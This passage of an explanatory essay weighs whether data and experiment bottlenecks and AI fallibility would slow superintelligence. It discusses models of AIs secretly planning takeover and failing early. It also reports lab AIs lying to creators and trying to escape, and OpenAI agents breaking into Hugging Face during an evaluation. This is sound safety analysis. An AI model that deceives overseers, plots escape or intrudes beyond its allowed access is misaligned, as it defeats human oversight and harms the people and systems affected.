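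A real superintelligence would start in a similar position, with a few centuries of published experiments to read. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their online supplement, that old data often contain answers nobody has noticed. When Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. A careful reasoner therefore had good grounds to accept it before astronomers first tested it against new observations, during the eclipse of 1919. Old data were enough in this case because astronomers had spent decades tracking Mercury, whereas Planck needed a new experiment because nobody before 1900 had measured the relevant light.

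### Fewer experiments, or faster ones

A better mind could also learn more from each experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest combining many tests into one, even if the results are hard to untangle. Suppose that one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain bacterium. A laboratory could number the chemicals in binary and make ten mixtures, one for each digit, putting into each mixture every chemical whose number has a 1 in that place. The right chemical's number has a 1 in each place where the mixture kills the bacterium and a 0 in the others. If the chemicals don't interfere with one another, ten tests can replace 1,000. All ten can run at once, but the laboratory still has to wait as long as a single test takes.

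The supplement also suggests finding a quicker test, building faster equipment, and designing a device that works whichever theory turns out to be true. It cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule because researchers kept improving their methods. This is good evidence that clever people can speed up slow research, although the project still took 13 years.

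Simulation may further reduce the need for experiments. A reader of juggins's post argued that an extremely intelligent mind would make almost no mistakes, because it would fit simulations to its data. A simulated glass of water can contain millions of molecules but need only a few adjustable numbers, since all the molecules follow the same rules. A handful of measurements could determine those numbers, and the simulation might then predict things nobody had measured.

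Learning from a simulation works only if the simulation has the same structure as the real thing, as the reader acknowledged. Voters and customers differ from one another in ways that water molecules do not. Chaos limits how long a simulation of a particular system stays accurate. The reader also made an exception for AIs smarter than the one running the simulation, because simulating such an AI would amount to building it.

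### Learning on the job

Much useful work depends on knowledge that is in neither physics papers nor simulations. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan debated this with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. Narayanan said that AI could learn to handle unusual cases, but would often have to learn this on the job in real organisations. That limits the speed of progress, because the data take time to arrive and people may not want a half-trained AI practising on them.

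Narayanan added that much depends on the consequences of errors. A user can throw away a poor research report written by an AI, but if the AI books the wrong flight, somebody has to pay for it. Trial and error therefore does much less harm in writing reports than in booking flights, which Narayanan thought helped explain why AI research tools had become useful before AI shopping agents.

Cotra suspected that AI could do most of its learning outside the real world. She suggested that after ten million practice runs on video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of 10 million. At 1,000 examples a day, collecting them would take ten days instead of 27 years. Narayanan agreed that such transfer would count strongly against his view. He said he would also change his mind if, within a year or two, somebody built a general personal assistant that worked reliably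 without special preparation.

Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher, takes Narayanan's side of the argument further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues that an AI improving itself in a data centre would keep getting better at its own tests without becoming much better at most real tasks. Programmers have left a vast record of their actual work online, but for most other jobs the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He sees no equivalent record of people raising money for a company or negotiating with an armed group.

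Reed adds that better learning algorithms can't extract a skill from data that doesn't exist. A simulation can't supply all the missing data either, because some of it is created only when people make choices. For example, nobody knows how customers will react to a new kind of product until somebody offers it to them, and the customers may not know either.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that the AI would first become superhuman at AI research, then design an algorithm that learned from as few examples as people do, so it would not need to master every job in advance. Forethought thinks companies could gather the remaining real-world data in a few months. Reed doubts that an AI could tell which of several learning algorithms was best without a wide range of real problems to test them on. He also says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck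 could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research itself requires skills that take real experience to acquire, such as choosing which experiments to run.

Both sides therefore expect AI to need data from the real world, and disagree mainly about how long collecting it would take. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI learned to win the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, which looks like the flexible learning Cotra had in mind, but games are easy to practise. AI's fast-rising score on the Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with Reed's view, because he would expect slow progress on such varied work. The score would be weaker evidence against him if the companies had paid professionals to supply practice data, since he expects AI to improve partly in that way.

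### Where thought can replace trial and error

Simulation suits tasks whose rules people already know, such as chess or much of chip design. Yudkowsky's argument fits problems where enough data to find the answer already exist but nobody has understood them, as with protein structure before AlphaFold. The Planck example applies where rival theories predict the same results for everything measured so far, so somebody has to build a new instrument to decide between them. Narayanan's and Reed's arguments are strongest for work that depends on how particular people respond, such as selling a new product or running a hospital ward.

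Long-term strategy may be the hardest thing to learn by any method. Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, points out that the only sure way to judge a long-term decision is to wait years and see what happens. A robot that tries to pick up a cup every ten seconds gets about three million results a year, while a company testing a ten-year plan gets one result a decade. An AI could run 1,000 companies at once and get 1,000 results, but it would still have to wait ten years for them.

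A commenter objected that people learn strategy mostly from other people's successes and failures, and that an AI could read about far more of these than any person could. Lee accepted the point but thought such records were misleading, because people pass on surprising stories and leave out details that don't suit them. Lee also warned that poor strategy would not make an AI safe if its engineering was good enough.

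If AI has to learn on the job, people will be able to see its failures. Cotra said she would prefer such a world because harms would first appear in small forms and people would have many chances to respond.

### Two thresholds

titotal expects the first AI with general human-level ability to be "a buggy mess", and finds this partly reassuring. An AI needs a certain level of ability to escape its developers and attempt a takeover. In titotal's view, it needs a far higher level to succeed. If so, many systems will be good enough to try and too flawed to win, and failed attempts should come first. Developers fix the faults they notice in an AI's intended work, but nobody would be testing a factory-planning AI for its skill at geopolitics.

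titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, adds a simple model, named after a video-game character who charges in before the rest of the team is ready. Suppose that 1,000 AIs are secretly planning to take over, and that each needs ten years to prepare. Their estimates of the time needed are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often after a little under four years, when it has no real chance. The accuracy of the other 999 doesn't matter, because the failed attack has already alerted everyone.

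The result depends on the AIs making independent mistakes. With only three AIs, the first attack would come after about 8.3 years on average. If all 1,000 were copies of one model and made the same estimate, none would be rasher than the others, and the attack would be as likely to come late as early. Companies tend to run many copies of a few models, so a small number of independent AIs may be more realistic, though titotal counts each new version as a separate AI.

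A cautious AI could also allow for its own uncertainty. Each of the 1,000 would have to add more than six years to its estimate for even the hastiest to be ready. titotal replies that waiting is risky, because people might discover the plan or a rival AI might act first. Some AIs might also accept very poor odds if they valued success highly enough.

Another reply is that the interval between the two thresholds may be short. *The Problem*, MIRI's introductory essay, argues that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. The interval's length depends on the speed of progress as well as the difference in ability. If success takes 100 times as much effective computing power as an attempt, and that power grows tenfold a year, the interval is two years. If AI research sped up 50-fold, as in the AI 2027 scenario, the interval would be about two weeks. titotal accepts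 that the argument fails in a sufficiently fast takeoff, but thinks such a takeoff is extremely unlikely.

### Whether an AI would know its limits

Some of titotal's readers thought that a capable AI would avoid plans it couldn't carry out. An AI that had never done a backflip would know that it hadn't, and would either choose a plan without backflips or find an innocent reason to practise them. titotal answered that any takeover would include steps nobody could practise, since there are no records showing how to run a secret worldwide conspiracy. The readers could reply that an AI aware of this would wait until it had improved.

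Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how well current models recognise gaps in their knowledge. It asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Then it takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

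Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The one with a rate of 59 per cent will also answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, so 72 per cent of its answers will be right. The one with a rate of 4 per cent will answer one or two of the other 40 wrongly, so 97 per cent will be right.

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, so self-restraint does not come automatically with ability. But Gemini 4 Argon's low rate suggests that companies can already train for it. The rate is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge. A model may guess because a wrong answer carries no penalty, even if it can identify which of its answers are guesses, and a model that declined every slightly difficult question would also have a low rate.

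Knowing whether one remembers a fact is also much easier than knowing whether a plan will work. Developers can train a model on millions of questions with known answers, but they have no similar collection of takeover plans, or even business strategies, with known outcomes. In Epoch AI's November tests, the models preferred their own work, which suggests that they judge themselves poorly on open-ended tasks. This supports titotal's view for now, but it is weak evidence about an AI that could improve its own judgement before it acted.

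### Whether people would heed a warning

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that early failures would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any visible disaster would probably come from a much weaker AI. People might then draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, companies might say the world needed better AI to defend against it.

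Yudkowsky and Soares add that people have already dismissed several warnings. Around 2010, some expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in laboratory tests, usually in contrived situations, and development has continued. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people can learn from a failure only if they understand what failed. After the 1967 Apollo fire, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

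titotal expects a stronger reaction, and points out that the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the COVID pandemic, which did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses. Both examples are real, so history doesn't settle how people would respond to an AI disaster.

The clearest recent case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and California later sued the company over it. It was not an attempted takeover, so it doesn't directly test titotal's prediction. But it does show that AI can fail in public well before it becomes a superintelligence, and the lawsuit suggests that such failures can draw a serious response. The leading companies proposed shared limits within months, though nobody has shown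 that the break-in prompted the proposals.

Narayanan thinks that people can make warnings more likely by measuring AI's abilities carefully, and that smaller failures let them build defences gradually. Cotra worries that companies might use their best AI mainly for their own research. Its early mistakes would then happen in private, and the public would first meet it after it had become much more capable. Narayanan said he would change his views substantially if he saw companies hand broad decisions to their AI systems. He supported rules that would let outsiders see whether this was happening.

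### Does fallibility make AI safer?

People disagree about whether AI would be safer or more dangerous if it kept making mistakes. titotal hopes the mistakes will give people more time, because a flawed AI with hostile aims would probably fail, and people could meanwhile use other flawed AIs for safety research. juggins worries about accidents and thinks the mistakes add danger.

Both can be right, since one is about long plans and the other about everyday work. Suppose an AI gets each step of any task right 90 per cent of the time. A hostile plan with 20 steps, all of which must succeed, would work only 12 per cent of the time, but 10,000 single-step jobs in hospitals and power stations would produce 1,000 errors. If the AI improved to 99 per cent, the jobs would produce only 100 errors, but the plan would work 82 per cent of the time. In this example, the AI's errors lose most of their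 power to stop a hostile plan just as it becomes reliable enough for people to trust it with more important work.

titotal also accepts the danger from accidents. In one of titotal's examples, a military drone that is fully committed to attacking only enemy soldiers mistakes a paintball club for a unit of them. An AI doesn't need to be especially intelligent to do great harm if people connect it to something dangerous. People with bad intentions could do harm with flawed AI too, and many more of them want to rob a bank or seize a company than to rule the world. Those aims are also much easier to achieve.

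Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that the danger from AI does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because an AI that never far exceeded human ability could still help a small group do what once took a large organisation. Even Narayanan, who expects change to take decades, told Cotra that the world was in a terrible position on pandemics, and that the risk would multiply if AI made biological attacks possible for more people. He wanted governments to spend heavily on pandemic defences whether or not AI kept improving.
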